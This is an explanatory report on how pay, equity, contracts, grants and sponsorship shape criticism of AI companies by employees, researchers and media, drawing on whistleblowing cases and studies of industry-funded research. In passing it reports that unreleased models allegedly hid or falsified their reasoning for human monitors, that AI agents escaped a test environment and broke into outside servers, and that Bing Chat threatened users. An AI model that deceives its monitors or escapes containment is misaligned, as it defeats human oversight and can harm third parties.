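# How money, contracts and law affect criticism of AI companies by their staff and by outside experts

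## Who can criticise an AI company, and why silence is hard to interpret

Criticism of AI companies comes from their current and former staff, and from outsiders who test, study or write about their products. Many of these critics also depend on the companies, because they draw a salary from them, own their shares, receive their grants or need their permission to do the work. The main companies concerned are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It is hard to measure how far money, contracts and law change what critics say, because unvoiced criticism leaves little trace.

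A financial tie is any pay, equity, grant, donation, advertising, licence fee or free service that links a critic to a company. Such a tie can create a conflict of interest, meaning that it could bias the critic's judgement, whether or not it does. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes an article in which seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments commit themselves to regulating AI. Five of them had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list, including one who was a vice-president of AI research at Meta. Those five had a conflict of interest, but their affiliations alone cannot show whether it affected the article.

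Self-censorship means withholding or softening criticism, without being told to, for fear of the consequences. Retaliation is punishment for speaking, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or exclusion from later work.

### What only the developers know

Most public information about a frontier developer's practices comes from the developer itself, by choice or because a rule requires it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, adds that employees disclose more only in exceptional circumstances. The report draws on a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on what they tell the public. The average score was 47 per cent for information about risks, 31 per cent for the measures taken against those risks, and 15 per cent for effects on society after release. The scores are dated, because California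 and New York have since passed laws on frontier AI, but the companies still hold the test logs and internal incident reports.

Companies can also be selective about what they publish. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults, but Casper and colleagues complain that it never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. In this case the public could at least see the behaviour, because the product was in use.

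Outsiders have even less to go on when a model is unreleased. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) relied on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed, for the claim that both companies hold models far more powerful than those on sale. Some of her sources also said that the most advanced of these models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for human monitors. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that its responsibility begins in training, and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. Outsiders cannot check the sources' account or the companies' assurances, because only the companies have the models and the test results.

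Some evidence from other industries suggests that insiders catch problems that professional checkers miss. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) cites a 2007 National Whistleblower Center report that credited whistleblowers with detecting 43 per cent of fraud cases in private corporations, against 19 per cent for auditors. These percentages can't be applied directly to AI, because the Center campaigns for whistleblowers and fraud is easier to recognise than a badly judged safety risk. They still make it plausible that formal checks alone would miss a good deal.

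### The critics and what they stand to lose

Current staff have the most direct knowledge, but a researcher sees only her own team's work and whatever else the access rules allow. The company controls her pay, her projects and her unvested equity, which is shares or share-like units that she has not yet earned and would lose if she left. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without showing cause. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* connects this with the large future payouts they would lose. Staff also have some power over the companies. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the companies fear their employees will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to hire and keep people.

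Former staff know only what they learned before they left, and in this field that knowledge goes out of date within months. They no longer have a salary to lose, but they may still hold shares and may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism, even if it is based only on public information. According to AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI company employees, he risked losing about $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned), or 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

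A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices, using the access the developer gives it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI then let staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, work from its offices for six days. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, METR based its published report on the access it had received. A developer can also pay an evaluator, restrict what it may publish, or decline to invite it back.

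Evaluators who use only public products are freer, but they are still bound by the company's terms of service. Bommasani and colleagues describe how these terms often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw risks a ban or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith testing would not bring such penalties.

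Academics work mostly from published papers and released models. Companies can offer them grants, computing power, data and second jobs, or withhold these. Company researchers are also their colleagues. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were each among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning.

Journalists and podcasters rely on what their sources tell them, but they can compare accounts from several companies, which hardly any employee can do. A company can offer them interviews, early access to products, advertising and licence fees in return for good relations. An outlet's interests can also make its coverage harsher. The New York Times, for example, has sued OpenAI and has also published detailed reporting on unease among AI companies' staff. The lawsuit is a reason to check that reporting against other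 accounts, but not to dismiss it.

Nonprofits range from research institutes to groups that lobby for regulation. They learn about AI companies from public documents and private conversations with insiders, and can be well informed if those conversations are informative. Some take donations from the companies or from people whose wealth is in company shares, and many want to be invited to meetings where the companies discuss their plans.

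### Objecting, criticising, whistleblowing and leaking

These critics can do quite different things, which public argument often runs together.

Internal objection is disagreement with colleagues or managers that stays inside the company. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, employees at several companies urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

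Criticism can rest entirely on public information. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes an essay in which Zoë Hitzig, who had just left OpenAI, criticised the company's reported interest in putting advertising into ChatGPT. She argued that advertising would give the company a reason to steer users' behaviour, an argument readers could assess without confidential information.

Whistleblowing means telling someone who may be able to act, inside or outside an organisation, about wrongdoing or danger that one knows of as an insider. In 2024 a Microsoft software engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, that the image generator Copilot Designer was producing violent content alongside images of children. Cortese and colleagues write that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes.

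A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever the motive and whether or not the law protects the release. In late 2026 someone leaked the text of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating privately. Wiblin used the text to argue that the bill would make it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. The leaker may not have worked at Anthropic, since the company had shown the draft to others.

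One act can fall under two of these headings. An engineer who gives a regulator a confidential test result without authorisation has both blown the whistle and leaked. The law may not protect her. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking, while a company can release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. The parties also disagree about which label applies. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for a breach of trust, while one of them said they were dismissed for putting safety first, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

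### Why companies keep secrets

Any company has reasons to keep some things confidential, and frontier developers have more than most. The clearest reason is security. Someone could steal a model's weights, the valuable numbers produced by training that make the model work, and a precise account of how someone broke a safeguard may help others break it. Developers also want to keep their training methods from competitors, because the methods cost a great deal to develop and a rival who learns them saves that money. Since Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models, American developers can present protecting these methods as a matter of national interest.

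A less obvious reason for confidentiality is that safety work needs frank discussion. People who expect their memos to appear in a newspaper will write more cautiously or not at all. In the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders described internal safety debates as daily and often highly critical, and said that the work required "a high degree of trust". On this view, confidentiality protects dissenters because it lets them be blunt, and be wrong, among colleagues. The argument has merit, but a company with something to hide can also use it, and an outsider usually cannot tell why a company is making it.

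Bommasani and colleagues suggest how to decide what to disclose and to whom. Facts that competitors already know can be made public with little harm, and commercially sensitive facts can go to a government able to keep them safe. General descriptions of a risk rarely help an attacker, but details of a specific vulnerability should go first to those who can repair it. By these standards, secrecy is easy to defend for model weights and unrepaired flaws, but much harder to defend for the existence of an incident or a bad safety test result.

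### What silence could mean

If the staff of a frontier developer say nothing in public about its safety practices, outsiders cannot tell why from their silence alone. The staff may agree with what the company is doing, or think it better than its rivals. They may not know about a problem on another team. They may fear the consequences of speaking out, or be bound by a non-disparagement agreement or a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids sharing confidential information. An employee who is worried may also accept the case for secrecy and be raising the concern internally.

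Employees' silence is evidence that they are content only to the extent that discontented employees would have spoken. At a hypothetical company, half the staff are worried about safety, and 5 per cent of the worried and 1 per cent of the rest ever criticise the company in public. The chance that a silent employee is worried is then 49 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for all staff. If speaking out were easier, and 40 per cent of the worried did it, the chance would fall to 38 per cent.

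The best example from within the industry is what followed Coxon's resignation. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Within days Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind had publicly voiced their own fears while still employed. Their contracts and shareholdings had presumably not changed that week, but speaking out had come to look less odd. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had been "very scared" of seeming too alarmist or extreme. That fits the timing, though Leahy is an interested witness, and the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier had made people more worried as well as more willing to admit it. The reporters also spoke to only about a dozen employees, who had chosen to talk.

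Staff may fear consequences other than dismissal. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. If many staff expect subtle retaliation, a count of sacked whistleblowers will understate the pressure on them, because a duller project or a missed promotion leaves no public record. But the fact that staff expect punishment is not evidence that the company would punish anyone.

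The number of people who speak out is also hard to interpret, because they are a selected group. Those who resign in protest probably hold stronger views than their colleagues, or have savings or good prospects elsewhere. When they leave, the remaining staff are less concerned on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. But not everyone who stays is content. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, urged worried staff to consider how they might use their leverage by staying, and some surely do.

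Mass statements have the opposite problem, because signing one can carry too little risk to show much. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and that Anthropic endorsed the petition. An Anthropic researcher who signed was therefore agreeing with her employer. The blogger thezvi, who enthusiastically supported the letter, observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that its wording let people sign without calling for a slowdown now or adopting any particular view of the danger. The signatures are decent evidence that concern about the pace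 of development is widespread, but they are almost no evidence of how many signers would criticise their own employer.

### Evidence that could tell the explanations apart

Disclosure records are the most basic kind of evidence. If evaluators publish who paid them and what they agreed not to reveal, and companies publish the terms they ask departing staff to sign, an observer can at least establish whether a contract could have caused a person's silence. The observer still cannot tell from these records what that person would have said without the payment or contract.

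Anonymous surveys can be used to collect unspoken opinions directly, but their quality varies enormously. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Of those asked why, 42 per cent named fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count towards the 82 per cent, even though the title mentions only safety. "AI workers" is also a far wider category than the staff of frontier developers, so the poll is weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic.

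AIWI has designed a narrower survey with Coventry University, open only to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about barriers to speaking and how companies handle concerns. Respondents need to be untraceable, but the researchers also need to know that they work at these companies, so AIWI recruits through selected routes and includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on survey completion to catch impostors. A nervous employee might well notice the contradiction. Even with perfect anonymity, people with a grievance would be more likely to respond.

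Researchers can also compare critics who have ties to an AI company with critics who don't. If company-funded academics judge the same product more kindly than unfunded ones, the funding may be the cause. Alternatively, the company may have funded people who already liked the product, or the funded academics may know more about it. A convincing comparison would have to match the two groups on expertise and on the opinions they held before the funding.

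Comparing what a person says before and after a tie to a company ends avoids part of that problem. In February 2026 Hitzig left OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, and both published their misgivings as they left. Leaving may have freed them to speak, but growing misgivings could also have caused both the resignations and the public criticism. People who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a family move, would make a better test. An even better test would be a company releasing all its former staff from a non-disparagement agreement on one day, because the timing would not depend on any individual's change of mind. A rise in criticism afterwards would suggest that the agreement had caused some of the earlier silence. If criticism did not rise, the former staff might have no objections to the company, or they might be holding back because they still own shares in it.

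## How company funding affects academic research and expert advice

Academics' ties to technology companies are easier to study than those of other critics, because academics publish under their own names and often say who paid for the work. These ties also matter for public policy because governments ask academics how to regulate AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10 per cent of those published between 2018 and 2022. The true share is probably higher, because the count includes only funding that authors acknowledged.

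A company can gain from such funding in several ways, and most of them require no dishonesty from the researchers.

### Choosing whom to fund

A company can fund researchers whose views or methods already suit it and not interfere with their work. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, use the history of medicine and a mathematical model to argue that this can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. The bias requires only that researchers in the field use different methods and that the field reward those who produce the most.

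Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Manufacturers funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. With this funding, these scientists often became leading figures in the field.

A made-up field of 100 laboratories illustrates the effect. Half of them use a method that finds harm from a product in 60 per cent of studies, and half use an equally respectable method that finds harm in 20 per cent. If every laboratory completes one study a year, 40 of the 100 studies report harm. A company then funds only the laboratories that use the second method, which lets each of them complete three studies a year. The field then produces 200 studies a year, of which 60 report harm. The share has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent, although no laboratory has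 changed its method or hidden a result, and peer reviewers would find nothing wrong with any of the papers.

The bias can also continue after the funding ends. The funded laboratories now write three-quarters of the papers, so if universities hire according to output, three-quarters of the next generation of researchers will use the second method. Even if the company then stopped paying, only 30 per cent of studies would report harm.

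*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* also warns that independent funding can make the distortion worse unless it comes with further restrictions. In the made-up field, a public funder that rewarded productive laboratories would mostly reward those the company had already helped grow. Similar selection could occur when companies give grants to AI safety nonprofits or advertise in the media, but the best evidence is about academic research.

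### Steering questions and controlling data

A company can steer a field by paying for good research on causes of harm other than its product. Tobacco companies promoted research into asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola funded research into inactivity and obesity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies do the same when they support research on how users spread misinformation and neglect how platform design encourages it. The individual studies may be correct and useful, but if nobody pays for research on platform design, readers will come to see users as the main problem.

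Companies have more direct power over research when they control the data it needs. In the mid-2010s most social media platforms let researchers collect data through official interfaces, but they have since withdrawn much of this access. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. Companies can also choose which researchers get access. In one collaboration with Meta, two academics with existing ties to the company led the work, and they could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

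AI researchers depend on companies for models as well as data. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined a sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of these, 87 used a model that someone else had already trained, and companies had produced nearly all of those models. Few universities could make their own. The paper cites estimates that training even a modest model cost well over a million dollars, and that companies' share of large AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021.

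Aitken and colleagues say that this reliance does not prove that companies have captured the field. A company's control also depends on how researchers use its model. The company can cut off a researcher's access if she can reach the model only through its own service, but once it has released the model for download, she can use it for research that embarrasses the company without asking permission.

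### Hopes of future grants and jobs

Funding can influence researchers who have not received it yet. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, argue that academics who need company money will adapt their questions to what the companies like. To show how many might be affected, they searched the published CVs of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could establish the funding history of 149 people, of whom 77 (52 per cent) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. Of the 33 who had written on AI ethics, 19 (58 per cent) had received such money. When they also counted past jobs and support during graduate study, the number rose to 32.

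These figures show that ties were common at four elite universities, but they have clear weaknesses. The authors could not establish the funding of another 118 people, and a single student internship years earlier counted as a financial association. In the paper's data, 48 of the 83 AI faculty with known funding (again 58 per cent) had received company money, so the companies do not seem to have singled out researchers who write about ethics.

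The CVs don't show what anyone hoped to receive. Hopes of a job may matter more than hopes of a grant, because a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry, according to earlier work that Gnewuch and Ruas cite. A doctoral student who plans to apply to Google DeepMind next year has a reason not to offend the company but has no tie to declare.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

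The most detailed evidence on undisclosed ties comes from research on social media, not AI. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for ties between the papers' 1,210 authors and four owners of social media platforms: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft.

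The team defined a tie as funding from one of these companies, employment there, or joint work with its employees. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of scholarly works, and the companies' own announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against another source. They counted only ties within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

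A reader could have identified a company tie in 20 per cent of the papers from the papers alone, and in 49 per cent with the public data. Of the 295 papers, 227 included an explicit statement that there were no competing interests, but 42 per cent of those 227 had a company tie. These roughly 95 papers make up almost a third of the total, which probably explains the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026).

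The 49 per cent figure includes every paper with at least one author who had a company tie, although only 21 per cent of authors had one. The most common tie was joint work with company employees, followed by funding, while employment was rare. The joint work did not have to concern social media, so an author who had written about something else with a Google engineer could count.

But the method misses many ties. When the team checked journal editors' published CVs, they found that public data had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Public data also rarely reveal unrestricted gifts, shareholdings or consulting work. The authors therefore regard their figures as a minimum. They are probably right about the number of ties, but it is unclear how many of those ties are strong enough to matter.

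The top tenth of authors received 79 per cent of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in the collection almost always had a company tie. A government looking for a social media adviser who is experienced and has no company ties would therefore have few people to choose from.

Academics with ties also helped decide what the journals published. The team identified 80 academic editors, who had handled 167 of the papers, and found that 34 per cent of these editors had a tie. The published papers mentioned none of these ties. Some editors with ties had handled papers by their recent co-authors, but the team found no editors without ties who had done so.

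The researchers estimate that 79.9 per cent of the papers had some company tie in their authorship or review. This estimate is less certain than the figure for authors alone, because most reviewers are anonymous and the researchers had to assume that they resemble the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published.

Company ties also varied by research topic. They were unusually common in papers about people sharing misinformation and unusually rare in papers about the dynamics of platforms, as would happen if companies were drawing attention towards users and away from their products. But harm to teenagers is one of the most damaging accusations against the platforms, and papers on mental health had only about the expected share of ties, so if companies were steering research, they did not do so on every topic where they had a motive.

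The study also cannot show that company ties caused the skew. Companies may have changed what researchers studied, or they may have supported people who already had those interests. The team compared topics, not findings, so the results do not show whether researchers with company ties reached more favorable conclusions. Papers with company ties received about twice as much attention from other researchers, the news and policymakers, but access to better data could explain that.

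### Disclosure in AI research

No equally thorough study has examined hidden ties in AI research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) classified the affiliations listed on 58,687 papers. Overall, 27.65 per cent of the papers had at least one author from a company, rising to more than a third in 2024. These figures count only ties that any reader can see, so they are not comparable with the 42 per cent for social media. They leave out grants, past jobs and consulting by authors who list only a university. Those ties can easily stay hidden because the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, had not made conflict-of-interest statements mandatory.

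Bak-Coleman and colleagues made a rougher check of disclosure in technology research in 2025. Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its grants or fellowships, but a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Comparing people with papers cannot give a rate of non-disclosure, but most academics write several papers, so routine disclosure would probably have produced many more acknowledgements. Bak-Coleman's team blames lax norms more than deceit. It found papers in which researchers named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests.

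An undisclosed tie benefits a company most when the research reaches decision-makers. Eric Schmidt, then of Google, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla take this example from the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit that had itself received money from Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google. Google gave the Oracle money as a reason to distrust the nonprofit's work. Company funding can therefore encourage criticism of a rival as well as discourage criticism.

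The seventeen researchers' article on evidence and AI regulation was also advice to policymakers. Casper and colleagues point out that the seventeen include, besides the Meta vice-president, co-founders of World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all companies that AI regulation might affect. A note added to the article in October 2024 states that several authors have unlisted affiliations, but it does not name the companies. Specialists probably knew about most of these affiliations already, but legislators' assistants probably did not, and the information would have been more useful to them.

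### The comparison with tobacco

The *Grey Hoodie* paper also makes the best-known comparison between technology companies' and tobacco companies' funding of academics. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists.

In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to cancer spread, American tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to co-operate with public health experts. They also set up a council to fund independent research. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on research that led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for work that blamed lung cancer on other causes,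 such as keeping pet birds.

Abdalla and Abdalla find that the technology companies followed a pattern similar to that of the tobacco companies, funding AI ethics institutes and conferences after public opinion had turned against them. They also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". The two industries behaved similarly, but as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge, this does not establish that their motives were similar. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release internal records, and no comparable set of documents existed for the technology companies.

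The comparison fails in other respects too. Cigarettes kill their users and have few benefits, whereas the paper concedes that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Tobacco companies also denied that their product was dangerous, while some leaders of frontier AI developers say publicly that theirs might be. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, signed the petition on pacing AI development. It is therefore hard to say what an AI company would want the academics it funds to find. A developer might welcome research on distant catastrophes, because it makes the company's models sound powerful, but be much less keen on research into faults that customers encounter today.

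In one way, AI researchers are worse off than tobacco researchers. A scientist could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but many questions about AI systems require access that only the developer can give.

The authors admit that they chose tobacco partly for the disgust it provokes, because computer scientists had dismissed milder versions of the argument. The choice may be persuasive, but it gives readers a reason to be careful. The authors also criticise the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI centre that gets about a third of its money from industry, for keeping quiet about its funders. One of the two authors was receiving money from the institute at the time and had previously been an intern at Google, which is a small piece of evidence against the paper's thesis.

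### What drug trials can show

None of these studies measures whether company money changes what researchers conclude. The best evidence on that comes from medicine. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, published their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in 2017.

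Sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to have results that favoured the sponsor's product, with a reported risk ratio of 1.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). The evidence on harmful side effects was too weak to show a difference. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results.

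The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Companies might also sponsor more trials of drugs that work, which would raise the ratio without bias. But a newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found a difference even among trials that all had company money. It reported that 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, against 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

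The most important finding for AI is that the sponsored studies were not obviously worse. They did as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer who looked only for bad methods would have missed the difference. TranspariMED (2017), which summarised the review, lists subtler ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as framing the questions and selectively reporting favourable results.

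Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a double standard in research with Meta. When Meta's researchers tested whether Facebook improved well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of seeing at least as large an effect by chance if there were no real one.) Joint studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter standard. In one of them, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers then corrected for the number of outcomes tested, which is good practice. This raised the p-value to 0.076, and they treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being research.

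The size of the effect in medicine does not apply to AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that researchers can compare drug trials because most reports declare their funding and many trials of similar drugs have similar designs. AI safety research has neither advantage. It is also often unclear which result would favour the sponsor. A paper showing that a model can help with a cyberattack may embarrass the model's developer or advertise the model's abilities.

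Even in medicine, the pattern is less regular outside clinical trials. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the experiments without company sponsorship. Sponsored researchers still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 studies against 21 of 28 for unsponsored researchers, though the difference could be due to chance. The medical evidence therefore makes it plausible that company money affects what AI researchers conclude, but it does not show how much.

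### What companies contribute

Defenders of industry ties reply that researchers would often do worse work without them. Companies have data, computing power and engineers that universities lack, and they know which problems come up in practice. Bosten and Kleinberg note that many of the main advances in language processing came from companies or their work with universities. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that academics with industry funding published more and that the funding let them examine newer and more interesting topics. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want a complete separation, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps their findings reach products.

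This reply works well for much technical research. If a company helps a university make a language model faster, the company's interest and the public's are roughly the same, and other people can test whether the model is faster. The reply is weaker for research on whether the company's product does harm, because the company gains from one answer and outsiders may be unable to check it. Praising companies for sharing data is also partly circular when academics lack the data only because the companies withhold it. And if industry-funded academics publish more, that advantage is what allows selection to tilt a field.

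Abdalla and Abdalla propose that companies could go on funding technical work, but that people who study the effects of technology on society should be financially independent. This division would be hard to make in AI safety, because a test of whether a model can deceive its users is both technical work and a study of the product's dangers. The researchers best able to run such a test may well have learned how at a frontier developer.

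### What disclosure can and cannot repair

Disclosing ties to companies is the easiest reform, and AI researchers could still do much more of it. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a paper and helps editors find reviewers without ties. Over time, it would also let people compare work done with and without company ties, as they already can in medicine. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a statement or checkbox when authors submit a paper. The demand has reached fields that once had little to do with industry. In July 2026, philosophers petitioned their journals to require disclosure, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

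Disclosure policies are not enough if journals don't enforce them. *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* all had such policies when they published the social media papers. TranspariMED reports that medical journals also often fail to enforce the requirement to disclose a sponsor's role. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), Bak-Coleman calls on journals to audit the social media research they have already published and correct the record. He and his colleagues also want penalties for authors, reviewers and editors who fail to disclose. Authors without industry ties could help by replacing "no competing interests", which now means very little, with a statement that nobody on the team has taken money from, worked for or collaborated with any AI company. Such a statement would be easy to check.

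Even perfect disclosure would not solve every problem. It does not tell readers how far to discount a finding. An honest researcher who discloses a grant may suffer for it, while a colleague who only hopes for one escapes notice. If nearly all experienced researchers have ties to companies, an editor may be unable to find a reviewer without them. Disclosure also does not prevent selection. In the hypothetical field of 100 laboratories, the share of studies reporting harm would still fall from 40 to 30 per cent even if every paper named its funder on the first page.

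Above all, disclosing funding does not help when research is never done, as can happen when outsiders cannot get the data to study how a product causes harm. Access to data and money for independent work would help more, provided the money does not simply follow the companies' earlier choices. The European Union has taken a first step on access with its Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from large online platforms.

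## Sponsorship, licensing and ownership in the media

Most people learn about AI companies from journalists, podcasters and online creators. Few of these commentators publish anything like the competing-interests statement in an academic paper. AI companies and their allies can advertise with them, pay them to post, license their work or buy their outlets. These arrangements can affect coverage without anyone giving an order, because a commentator who depends on the money can work out what might endanger it.

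### Advertising and podcast sponsorship

Audiences can normally tell when an advertiser is paying for their attention. In a 2024 letter, staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn the public about risks. TIME's web page reporting on the letter also carries labelled advertising from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Nothing on the page suggests that the advertiser influenced the report. But readers would not know if an editor dropped a story for fear of losing an advertiser.

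Podcasts mix advertising more closely with journalism, because hosts often read the advertisements themselves. In autumn 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, began distributing *Machine Gods*, a podcast about the AI industry by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, formerly of The New York Times. The hosts own the show, while NPR licenses it and sells the sponsorships. In NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026), NPR's public editor, Kelly McBride, described feeling a disconnect when the hosts analysed the industry and then recommended Doppel, a service that uses AI agents to guard against impersonation. NPR agreed to host-read advertisements because sponsors pay more for them. Its editors review episodes only when an excerpt will air on one of its news programmes.

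The sponsors McBride lists include the app builder Lovable and the cybersecurity company Cloudflare, but no frontier developer. They have little reason to mind a harsh episode about OpenAI, though several of them benefit if listeners keep thinking AI is worth buying. Another sponsor, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that encourages people to pursue careers reducing the risks of AI, so it benefits if listeners take those risks seriously. Because the show has several sponsors, the hosts can also afford to lose one. A show that got most of its income from a single AI company would be under much more pressure.

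### Paid posts by online creators

Companies also pay creators to promote AI products to their followers. Aftermath's *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* quotes an unnamed person who told CNBC that Microsoft and Google have paid between $400,000 and $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. Entrepreneur's *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* reports that some creators also get travel, event invitations and early access to tools. A Microsoft executive told Fortune (2025) that influencers gave the company better value than traditional media, but neither he nor the influencers would disclose the influencers' pay.

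A labelled advertisement for a chatbot misleads few people, but the payment for it could have a larger effect on the creator's unpaid posts. A creator who hopes for another six-figure contract has a reason not to make a video about the chatbot's mistakes, and followers have no way of knowing that the creator held back.

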